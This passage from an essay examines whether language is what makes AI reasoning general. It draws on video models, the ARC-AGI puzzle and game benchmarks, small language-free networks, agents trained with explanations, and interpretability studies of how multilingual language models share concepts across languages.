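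Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that Veo 3, Google's video generator, can do tasks it was not specifically trained for. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. It could outline the objects in a picture, show which things float, and move a red circle through a maze to a green one. It solved 78% of small mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released only months earlier.

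Veo 3 still relies on language. Every task came with an instruction in English, which a language model rewrote before the video generator received it. Wiedemer and colleagues think some solutions, such as completed Sudokus, probably came from that language model. The generator must also have learned to connect words with video, or it could not follow instructions. The paper's main text does not report how much text the generator was trained on.

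To check that the video generator, Veo 3, was contributing something, researchers gave some of the same images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts pictures. Gemini could not reliably solve the mazes, complete symmetrical patterns or plan a robot's route from the image alone, so generating a video probably helps with such problems. But Veo 3's results still depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. When it had to complete random patterns symmetrically, its success rate was 64 percentage points higher with the best wording than with the worst.

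Veo 3's reasoning was also patchy. In one test, it had to change an object in the same way as an example. It could copy a change of colour or size, but it did worse than chance on reflections and rotations. Even if Veo 3 had learned without any text, these results would fall short of the strong and systematic reasoning that Rothschild's condition requires.

### Puzzles without words

ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, gives language-free systems a better chance because the puzzles contain no words. The computer scientist François Chollet introduced them in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. For example, the rule might be to flip the pattern from left to right and turn its largest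 shape red.

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the second version of the puzzles, from March 2025, has the same format as the first, but the solver usually has to combine several rules. People take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about five minutes on one from the second.

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as green for "go", and kept only games that at least two out of ten people could finish on their first try.

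Systems score higher when they use fewer moves. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a good human player took by the number the system took, and squares the result. If the person took 10 moves and the system 20, the system gets (10/20)², or 25%. If the system took 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score nothing. A system could therefore win nearly all the games and still total only 60% because it used too many moves.

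### Tiny networks that learn only the puzzles

Most AI systems did poorly on the first version for five years. In 2020, the best of 913 competing teams solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of handwritten rules. In late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5%, according to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The success of a language-trained system on wordless puzzles seemed to fit Rothschild's view very well.

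In 2025, two small models trained without language did well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model consists of two networks that work at different speeds and has 27 million weights in all. It scored 40.3%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the pair with a single network of 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 45%. It outscored several well-known language models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than a ten-thousandth as many weights.

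Neither network learned from text or receives instructions. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model learned from only about a thousand examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Tiny Recursive Model starts each puzzle with a provisional answer and a set of numbers it uses as scratch paper. It updates these numbers several times, taking account of the puzzle and the current answer, then uses them to revise the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, which gives it a chance to correct earlier mistakes.

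*Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites later analyses suggesting that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's success came mostly from repeated revision, and less from its two levels. Such revision seems to let a network reach answers it couldn't reach in one pass, even when none of the steps are in words.

Language models have since gone far ahead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives results on all three versions for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

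| Version | What the solver has to do | Tiny Recursive Model | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | 45% | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Find and combine several rules | 8% | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out how to win an unfamiliar game | – | 30.2% |

The last cell for the Tiny Recursive Model is empty because the model turns one grid into another and cannot explore a game. Its score falls sharply even on the second version, which has the same format as the first.

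Part of the language models' lead may come from practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours, without explaining the code or mentioning ARC. The model used the right colours anyway, so it had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and learn from the correct solutions. After such practice, a language model's score is weaker evidence that it can learn something new, and its advantage over the small networks may owe as much to practice as to language.

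### How language models play wordless games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 were meant to be harder to prepare for than those in earlier versions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and the game, and this one carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, presumably with the second harness.

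Memory had also held back an earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%, but scored 38.3% when OpenAI preserved its reasoning. The figures may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a smaller gain. Still, a model with a very low score may be able to reason about the game but keep forgetting what it has found out.

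Astra's way of playing fits Rothschild's explanation. It turned what it saw into logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. Opus 5 translated some of the games into algebra. So although the games contain no language, the best AI players we know of describe them in compact symbols before deciding what to do. Shorthand and algebra are not ordinary English, but these models learned to use such notation from text people wrote.

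As recently as May 2026, Rothschild wrote that no AI system could learn a new video game as fast as people do. Astra now can, at least for these simple, turn-based games. If anything, this supports his claim about language, because Astra is a language model and reached this standard before any of the language-free systems discussed here.

Astra's success cannot be credited to language alone, however. The foundation says that even recent language models do poorly on the first set of puzzles when they must answer without working through the problem first. Astra's developers also used reinforcement learning, and current models usually learn from images as well as text.

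### Whether the claim still stands

The Tiny Recursive Model might seem to meet the broadest of Rothschild's conditions. It has no language, and it scores higher than some large language models did in 2025 on puzzles designed to test general intelligence. Rothschild's defenders could reply that the puzzles do not need general reasoning. But if they gave that reply every time a language-free system succeeded, nothing could count against his view.

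Under Rothschild's definition, general reasoning has to combine many subjects. For example, judging whether a roll of paper will fall off a table, and whether its owner will be annoyed, takes some physics and some psychology. A network that can only turn one grid into another can't attempt this, however well it does on ARC. If we fix this standard in advance, we can say the network fails because of its narrow range without changing our minds about how hard the ARC puzzles are.

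The same standard applies to language models. A high score on ARC doesn't show that Opus 5 or Astra reasons well in general, and there is some evidence that such scores overstate how well they reason. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. The case for calling language models general is based on the many other things they can do, from diagnosing illnesses to explaining jokes.

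By this standard, Rothschild's negative claim still holds for the systems described here. AlphaZero reasons about board positions, V-JEPA 2 about movement, and the Tiny Recursive Model about patterns in grids. None of them handles causes, numbers and people's motives together. Veo 3 comes closest to that range, but it learned from language and takes instructions in it.

Rothschild attributes the advantage of text to its compactness, but this explanation is less secure than his claim, because text also differs from video in content. People write down their reasons, suspicions and prices, none of which a camera records directly. Rothschild concedes that a language model can't learn a language without also learning a lot about the world. A very long and carefully chosen collection of videos might do nearly as well as text if this information matters most, but not if compactness does.

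### More money and more data

The amount of training data gives little support to the idea that language models are more general only because companies have spent more on them. At the video quality that Rothschild assumes, a million hours of video would take up about 360 terabytes, while a trillion tokens of text, at roughly four characters each, take up about four. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, learned from about one terabyte and picked the sensible continuation of an everyday scene half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. V-JEPA 2 had access to hundreds of times as much raw data, but none of the results described above suggest a comparable range of knowledge.

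The comparison is a little unfair to V-JEPA 2, because Talkie's test is in words and a video network can't take it. But it shows that language models didn't become general simply by receiving more bits. Rothschild would say they received more useful bits. He argues that a system learning from text gets much more training relevant to inference in the same amount of time. On this view, language models did have more to learn from, because they learned from language.

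It is harder to rule out that language models have a wider range of abilities because companies spent more money on them. Companies also invested in language-free systems, as the commercial research on video games that Rothschild mentions shows, but a company that wants a program to win at games has little reason to teach it about jokes or arithmetic. The history of language models is better evidence against this explanation. GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, but by 2019 it could already write about many subjects and had some common sense about everyday scenes. Language models showed this range before companies spent as much as they do now, which suggests that the range attracted investment at least as much as it resulted from it.

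Later spending could still explain why language-free systems haven't caught up. A fair test would train one network on text and another on silent video without captions or written signs, give both the same budget, and compare them on wordless problems about objects, quantities and people's intentions. None of the work described here makes that comparison. A less expensive experiment is to give one agent language without changing the rest of its design.

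## Artificial agents that are given language as a tool

In AI, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a game. Many agents learn by reinforcement, trying actions and becoming more likely to repeat the ones that are rewarded. Researchers can train two copies of an agent in the same world and give language to only one. This is close to a controlled trial, unlike a comparison between V-JEPA 2 and a language model, which differ in almost everything.

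An agent with language may do better than one without it for several reasons. A word may label the feature that matters, or an instruction may break a long task into steps. The language may also come from a pretrained model that already contains a lot of information about the task, in which case the agent has gained knowledge as well as language.

### Finding the odd one out

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), Lampinen, Roy and colleagues put an agent in a room with four objects and rewarded it for picking the odd one out. For example, one object might be green and the other three purple. In other respects the objects came in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons, so an agent that looked at only three of them might see a single triangle and wrongly pick it.

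Some of the agents also had to predict explanations. When they faced an object, they had to produce a sentence describing its properties, and after choosing one, a sentence explaining why the choice was right or wrong. A program supplied the correct sentences during training, but the agents never read them as input, and they received no explanations when Lampinen and colleagues tested them.

| Task | With explanations | Without explanations |
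|---|---|---|
| Odd one out on a flat grid | 91% | 62% |
| Odd one out in a 3D room | 93% | 30% |
| Experiments with a wand, easy | 97% | 24% |
| Experiments with a wand, hard | 91% | 25% |

In the wand tasks, only one kind of difference, such as colour, earned a reward, and the agent had to find out which. It had three practice rounds in which no object was unique at first, but it could use a magic wand to change one object's colour, shape or texture. It then picked an object that had become unique and saw whether it got a reward. In the fourth round, the wand no longer worked and a correct choice was worth ten times as much. The agents that had learned to predict explanations carried out useful experiments, and the others did no better than guessing, which would be right about 25% of the time.

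Explanations might help only because they give a network more to learn from, so Lampinen and colleagues tried several alternatives. Explanations taken at random from other rooms had no benefit. With true sentences about the room that ignored what the agent was doing, agents learned more slowly on the flat grid and learned nothing in the wand tasks. Training the agents to reconstruct the whole image gave them much more information than a sentence does, but it wasn't enough without explanations. Letting the agents read the explanations didn't help, nor did having them practise fetching an object of a named colour or shape.

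Predicting explanations seems to have helped by drawing the agents' attention to features they would otherwise have neglected. On the flat grid, agents without explanations learned to spot an object in an unusual position and partly learned to spot one of an unusual colour, but they hardly learned to spot an unusual shape or texture. When only position and colour mattered, explanations made no difference.

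### Which feature the agent learns

Lampinen and colleagues tested this directly by training agents in rooms where one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could get every reward by using any one of the three features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

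Agents without explanations chose by colour 55% of the time, by shape 24% and by texture 15%. Agents that had learned to predict explanations mentioning only one feature chose by that feature 96% of the time when it was colour, 88% when it was shape and 86% when it was texture. The rewards fitted all three features equally well, so the explanations must have made the difference. This is strong evidence that labels can determine what an agent learns from the same experience.

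This kind of result would also support the developmental claim about language, because training with words made the agents better at a task without words. But the program that wrote the explanations knew the answers, so the agents trained without explanations lacked information as well as language. Lampinen and colleagues accept that an agent might do just as well by predicting something other than language, provided that it highlighted the same features. They cite earlier work in which predicting an abstract code helped a network reason about relations.

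These agents also started with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions of similar sentences, whereas a person can learn from a single explanation. Models that already know a language come closer to learning the way people do. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that language models did much better at odd-one-out tasks when their prompts included explanations or worked reasoning.

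### Whether the help has to be in words

*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) compared different kinds of description. The agent uncovered tiles on a four-by-four board to find a hidden red pattern. It gained a point for most red tiles and lost a point for each white one, so it did best if it could guess how the pattern continued.

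The experiment used two sets of boards. People made the first set by taking turns choosing the colour of a hidden tile so that the whole board would follow a very simple rule. A neural network that had learned from those boards made the second set, which had similar statistics, such as the average number of red tiles. People did better on the boards made by people, while the agent did better on the network's boards. The agent had trained only on the boards made by people, so it had evidently learned something different from what people know.

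Kumar and colleagues then trained agents to predict a description of the board while playing. Some descriptions came from people, who often mentioned lines, letters or other shapes. Others listed the row and column of every red tile. Training with human descriptions made agents better at the human boards and worse at the network's boards, so they did better on the human boards, as people did. Training with the lists also improved agents' play, but they still did better on the network's boards. Since the lists were in English and gave the position of every red tile, neither language nor complete information was enough to produce the human pattern.

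Kumar and colleagues also tested computer programs in place of words, using DreamCoder to write short programs that drew the boards. An agent that learned to predict a summary of these programs also came to prefer the human boards when DreamCoder could save routines it used often and build new programs from them. When DreamCoder had to write every program from basic movements, the agent's preference wasn't statistically significant. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could save routines.

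The agents seem to have benefited from compact descriptions built from reusable concepts. Language conveniently provides such descriptions because speakers have already worked out many of the concepts. One weakness in the comparison is that a pretrained language model turned the English descriptions into numbers for the agent to predict, and it may have represented "U shape" better than a list of coordinates. The programs avoid this problem because the network that summarised them had learned only from boards and programs. Still, the agents became more like people on only one small puzzle, and this does not show that they became more general, since they got worse at the network's boards.

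### Exploring by description

An agent that rarely gets a reward needs some other reason to try new things. Designers often reward it for reaching unfamiliar situations, but this can waste its time. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette but gets rewards for visiting every room in the house when it should be using the stove.

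Mu and colleagues added language to two existing methods for training agents. In the first, a teacher network sets places for the agent to reach and makes them harder as the agent improves. In the new version, the teacher set goals in words, such as "go to the red door". The second method rewards the agent for moving from a familiar situation to an unfamiliar one. The new version also rewarded it for reaching a situation with an unfamiliar description. Across 13 tasks, the versions with language did 47% to 85% better than the originals.

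Most of this evidence supports the value of labels. Two rooms can differ in hundreds of details and still have the same description, so an agent that looks for new descriptions ignores many differences that don't matter. The teacher's goals also divide a long task into steps, although the teacher had to learn which goals to set. But the games supplied the descriptions, so their designers had already decided what was worth mentioning. Even so, most messages didn't help with the task, and an agent rewarded for every message failed to learn.

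*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2022) used models that had learned from captioned images to judge whether a scene was new, and this improved exploration in 3D worlds. Here too, the agent benefited from knowledge it had not acquired itself, because the pretrained models had already learned which differences people tend to mention.

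### Voyager

Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, uses language for nearly everything it does, whereas the agents in the experiments described so far used it for a small, well-defined job. Minecraft players gather materials and make tools that let them reach better materials. Wang, Xie and colleagues built the agent around GPT-4 without changing the model's weights (*Voyager*, 2023).

Voyager receives a written description of its surroundings and possessions. GPT-4 proposes a task that should be neither too easy nor too hard, then writes a short program to carry it out. If the program fails, GPT-4 gets the error messages and tries again. Another copy of GPT-4, the critic, judges whether the task is complete. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later project that also uses images, explains that the critic can identify when the agent lacks materials or has tried to make something that doesn't exist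 in the game. Voyager stores each successful program with a description of what it does, so it can find the program later and use it in longer ones.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. It took an average of 21 rounds to make iron tools, while AutoGPT, one of the other agents, took 135. Voyager made a diamond tool in only one of three runs, but the other agents never made one.

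The stored programs are good evidence that breaking a task into steps helps. Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. It completed every task in all three attempts, in an average of 18 to 21 rounds. Without its stored programs, it failed once and usually took longer. With the same programs, AutoGPT also completed some tasks that it had failed without them. The order of tasks mattered even more, as Voyager found 93% fewer items when it attempted tasks in a random order.

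However, choosing a good order takes some knowledge of Minecraft, which GPT-4 had learned, imperfectly, from text. It proposed making a copper sword, which the game did not contain, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. Wang and colleagues also found that Voyager collected 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when GPT-3.5 did. Both models wrote fluent English, so most of the difference must come from what else GPT-4 had learned, especially about programming.

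Voyager shows the value of imported knowledge more clearly than the value of language. It was compared only with other agents that used language models, not with an agent that lacked one. Wang and colleagues chose not to make that comparison because other Minecraft agents have to interpret images and control each movement, while Voyager receives information as text and uses ready-made commands. One of those agents, DreamerV3, learned to collect diamonds without a language model.

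### Advice from another player

In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) compared the same agent with and without language, and tested people in the same way. They had 120 people play games made of coloured squares without being told the rules. Some had only their own experience to go on, while others also read advice from an earlier player, either a person or an artificial agent. The artificial agents played the same ten games under the same three conditions.

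The agent keeps 20 candidate sets of rules and revises them as it plays. If T is a set of rules, E is the agent's experience and L is the advice, it judges each candidate by the formula

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

P(T) is higher for simpler rules. To estimate P(E | T), the agent simulates the game under those rules and counts how often the events it has seen happen in the simulation. For P(L | T), it uses a version of Llama to estimate how likely a player who believed those rules would be to write that advice. Suppose two candidates are equally probable before the agent reads "avoid yellow", and yellow squares are deadly in only one of them. If Llama is nine times as likely to write the advice under that candidate, the candidate's probability rises from 50% to 90%.

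Advice helped both people and agents avoid dangerous objects and make important discoveries sooner. Because the colours meant different things in different games, Llama could not have learned in pretraining that yellow was deadly. That information came from another player's experience, and the pretrained model could interpret it. The advice also worked as a label, marking which objects the player should watch.

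GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when OpenAI preserved the model's earlier reasoning, which suggests that a model can benefit from its own words as well as from someone else's.

### Turning speech inward

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that children learn to use language in this way by copying conversation. An adult guides a child through a task, and the child later repeats similar guidance aloud and eventually silently. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) proposes building autotelic agents, meaning agents that set their own goals, that develop similarly.

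Some agents only learn from language that others provide, while others also produce it for themselves. Only the second kind can work without a companion to supply the language. Lampinen's agents are an early example, because they learned to generate the explanations they had first received from a program. Another agent, IMAGINE, invents goals by recombining descriptions of goals it already knows, which is easier than inventing a new goal as an image. In a third system, AlfWorld, a planner trained first in a text-only world sets intermediate goals for a separate controller in a simulated physical world. This supports the idea that language helps to divide up tasks.

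Colas and colleagues also warn that learning from culture can teach an agent to ignore promising ideas, as when astronomers were slow to accept that the Earth goes round the Sun. They therefore want agents to test and correct what they inherit. Their paper is a research proposal, and in 2022 only a few systems produced any language for their own use.

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a large language model is itself a general intelligence, because it has no lasting goals, no memories of its own life and no stable point of view. He suggests using it as the inner speech of a larger system, where it would help coordinate separate components for perception, memory and action.

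One of Buckner's examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. Researchers asked it to put coloured blocks into bowls of a different colour. One component described the scene in words, a language model chose the next move, and another component reported whether the move had worked. The descriptions and reports all went into the same prompt. When a block was too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one. Buckner also discusses Voyager. GPT-4 proposes the tasks for this system, so it is closer to inventing its own goals than Buckner suggests. He thinks it still lacks that ability.

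Buckner concludes that inner speech is one of several aids to thinking, along with mental images and counting on one's fingers, and he doesn't claim that all reasoning needs it. In one study he cites, people who reported having almost no inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but were not significantly worse at switching between tasks. It is unclear whether the other components of an artificial system could understand a language model's words well enough to use them in reasoning.

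His examples are better evidence that language can coordinate a system than that the language model is just one component among many. Inner Monologue's other parts recognise objects, move them and check the results, while the language model interprets the request and works out what to do when something goes wrong. Lampinen's agents learned to find odd objects and do experiments with a wand, but learned nothing about cooking or arithmetic. Those of these agents with the widest knowledge got it from a pretrained language model, so their success doesn't show that adding language to a narrow agent makes it general.

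## Multilingual models and concepts shared between languages

Most large language models learn from text in several languages, usually with far more English than anything else. Such a model might answer a question in French using separate machinery for French, which would be the nearest thing to thinking in French. It might translate the question into English, work out the answer and translate it back. Or it might turn the question into a form that belongs to no particular language. The example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku activated a pattern for Texas while working out Austin from Dallas used a question in English, so it couldn't show which of these the model does.

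### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often has several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute made up of 30 million features. A feature works like a neuron, but it is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as heat. The researchers then traced which features had influenced each answer.

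In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features detected the language of the prompt, partly from its quotation marks, and determined the language of the answer. Of the 27 features in the shared parts, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced one part of the computation at a time. When they suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. Replacing the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

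These results are strong evidence against separate mechanisms for each language, at least for this question. However, the synonym features began to change the answer only at about four times their normal strength. The method also satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues have tried, and their published examples are the successful ones.

To see how common this sharing is, they took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active in each version. They measured overlap the same way as Han's team and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. The versions overlapped much more in the middle layers than in the first and last layers, which were highly specific to each language.

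Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. The increase was especially large between Chinese and English or French, where a shared alphabet can't explain it. Larger models may therefore depend less on the wording of a question, but comparing two models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between them.

### Why the middle layers look English

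English still has a special position in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose shared features for largeness often affect English words more directly than French or Chinese ones. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had already found a more striking sign of English's special position in Llama 2, whose training text was almost 90% English.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its state, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. The logit lens applies these final steps to a state from an earlier layer, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there.

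Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", the French for "flower". Across many such prompts, the lens gave almost every token a similar probability in the first 40 of the largest version's 80 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70 it favoured the English word, here "flower", and only in the last ten layers did it favour the Chinese one, 花. The same pattern appeared when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, a task that involved no translation.

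Llama 2 may use English as its working language, which is the obvious reading, or it may use abstract concepts that happen to lie nearer to English words. For example, a state might represent only the concept of a flower. If the model ties "flower" to that concept more closely than it ties 花, the two words might score 9 and 6. The lens would then make "flower" about 20 times as likely as 花 (e³ ≈ 20), even though nothing in the state is specifically English.

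Wendler and colleagues prefer the second reading because most of the state in the middle layers has little to do with choosing the next word. They measured how closely each state aligned with the model's output words, relative to how closely those words aligned with one another. This ratio stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese became dominant. The rest of the state can hold information about context or the target language, but the logit lens can't detect it.

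Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, give English a larger role. In French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, the models they studied produced states close to English for the words that carry most of the meaning, then translated them. They also tried steering, which means adding numbers to a model's state to push its output in a chosen direction. Steering worked better with numbers calculated from English text than from text in the language the model was using. The English bias therefore has practical effects and isn't just a product of the lens. But English text might give a cleaner estimate of an abstract concept only because the models know English best.

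The semantic hub hypothesis extends the second reading beyond languages. It borrows a theory from neuroscience in which a central hub in the brain combines information from the different senses. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that texts with the same meaning in different languages have similar states in the middle layers, and that models treat arithmetic expressions, images and audio in a similar way. When a picture's state resembles that of an English word, a shared concept explains the resemblance better than translation does, because a picture isn't in any language. However, the image and audio models had learned to connect pictures and sounds with words, so they don't show that such a hub would develop without language.

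### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave the smallest Llama 2 two prompts. One asked it to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the other asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the model's internal state at the end of the first prompt into the same layer of the second. When they copied it at any of the first 12 layers, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. Copying at about layers 12 to 16 made it write "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and copying at later layers made it write "libro", the Italian for "book". The model had determined the output language before the concept, so the two can vary separately.

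This result left open whether the model had separate German and French versions of the concept. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" over prompts that translated it between several different pairs of languages, and put the average into the lemon prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been an incoherent mixture. Instead, the model became more likely to write the Chinese for "book" than when they copied the state from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts for the same two languages didn't help. They found the same improvement in other models with different sizes and training data. A model could also write a definition from an averaged state.

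The experiment doesn't rule out that the model works internally in English. A model that first translated every word into English would also have similar states for "book" in German, Russian and Chinese, and the average of those states would still mean "book".

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the swaps on 26 versions of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, saved at intervals during its training. In one example, they inserted an averaged state for "mill" while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French, and it wrote "moulin", the French for "mill". When the output was Chinese or Russian, states averaged over languages other than English worked as well as states taken from English alone, or better. This is some evidence that the concept isn't really an English word. But the English states came from a single task, copying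 a word, so the others may have benefited from averaging.

Swaps between languages already worked early in training, and states from English alone did not clearly work any sooner. EuroLLM therefore doesn't seem to have built a separate set of concepts for each language and merged them later. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) also found nearly identical representations across languages in models trained on different mixtures of languages, and found that the choice of output language emerges in later layers. Other work reviewed in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) suggests that models also share some grammatical concepts across languages.

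When Körner and colleagues had native speakers check the translations, they found that some of the improvement from averaging came from the model switching between two meanings of a word rather than translating better. The French word "avocat" can mean either a lawyer or an avocado, and EuroLLM sometimes used the avocado meaning. Few other languages use one word for both, so the averaged state favored the lawyer meaning, which the test expected. Both teams also tested only simple, single words. Dumas and colleagues mention that a concept like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently.

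### States that a model can put into words

A concept that isn't specific to French or Chinese can still be closely tied to words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal representations that Claude models can put into words and tested what the models use them for.

They started by improving the logit lens, which works poorly in earlier layers because it assumes that every layer uses the same code. For each layer, they estimated how a small change to the state would alter the final state, at that token and later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. Apart from a rescaling step, the logit lens computes softmax(Uh), and their Jacobian lens computes softmax(UJh). The Jacobian lens ranks words by how strongly a state tends to make the model output them at some point,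 even if not immediately.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer for 70% of the two-step questions in a test set.

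Gurnee and colleagues also tested the opposite of "small" again, this time asking for it in Chinese. The lens showed the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the patterns for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". They describe this as thinking in English "in some sense". The experiment shows that a pattern with an English label helps to produce a Chinese answer, but an abstract concept that lies nearer to English would have the same effect.

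In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and then a question or instruction about it. The researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
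| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, with a French sentence added, changes language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. The model needed the pattern to name the language or infer something from it, but not to write in Spanish.

Suppressing the strongest of these patterns, regardless of what they represented, had a similarly selective effect. At the highest setting, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model remained fluent and could still judge whether sentences were grammatical and whether a text was favourable. Formal competence thus seems to depend much less than multi-step reasoning on the states a model can put into words, although translation suffered too.

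These states are verbal in a limited sense. The lens can only output a list of words, so this alone doesn't show that a state is made of words. The swaps are better evidence that the states are verbal. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of the unspoken step, such as "spider", into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the representation's variance, but replacing it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Replacing the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when they stopped it from influencing the first part.

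The model therefore reasons largely with representations that it could report in words, though they aren't sentences. About 25 of the patterns are typically active at once, and their sum has no word order, so it can't by itself distinguish "Mary loves John" from "John loves Mary". The lens may also miss concepts that take several tokens to write. Swaps worked poorly for small numbers, which the model may handle in some other way.

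### Where the language still matters

Models don't answer a question equally well in every language, so they don't share everything between languages. Even a shared concept helps little if the model can't connect it to the words in its input. English made up between a third and a half of EuroLLM's training text, French about 6% and Estonian about 1%, and the model's accuracy at translating words broadly followed these shares. Swahili, Welsh and Cantonese weren't in the training text. EuroLLM mostly failed with Swahili and Welsh but handled Cantonese, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin.

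When a swap inserted a concept directly, the model could skip most of the work of understanding the original word, and the input language mattered much less. The output language still mattered, with Russian gaining less than Chinese, and Chinese less than English. Part of the gap between languages therefore arises before the model reaches the shared concept, and part when it puts the concept into words. In the last tenth of its training, EuroLLM learned from texts translated between many languages, rather than mainly to or from English, and its accuracy improved most for languages with less training text.

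Wendler and colleagues cite studies in which models answered non-English questions better after first translating them into English. This step would not help if models always translated the questions equally well internally.

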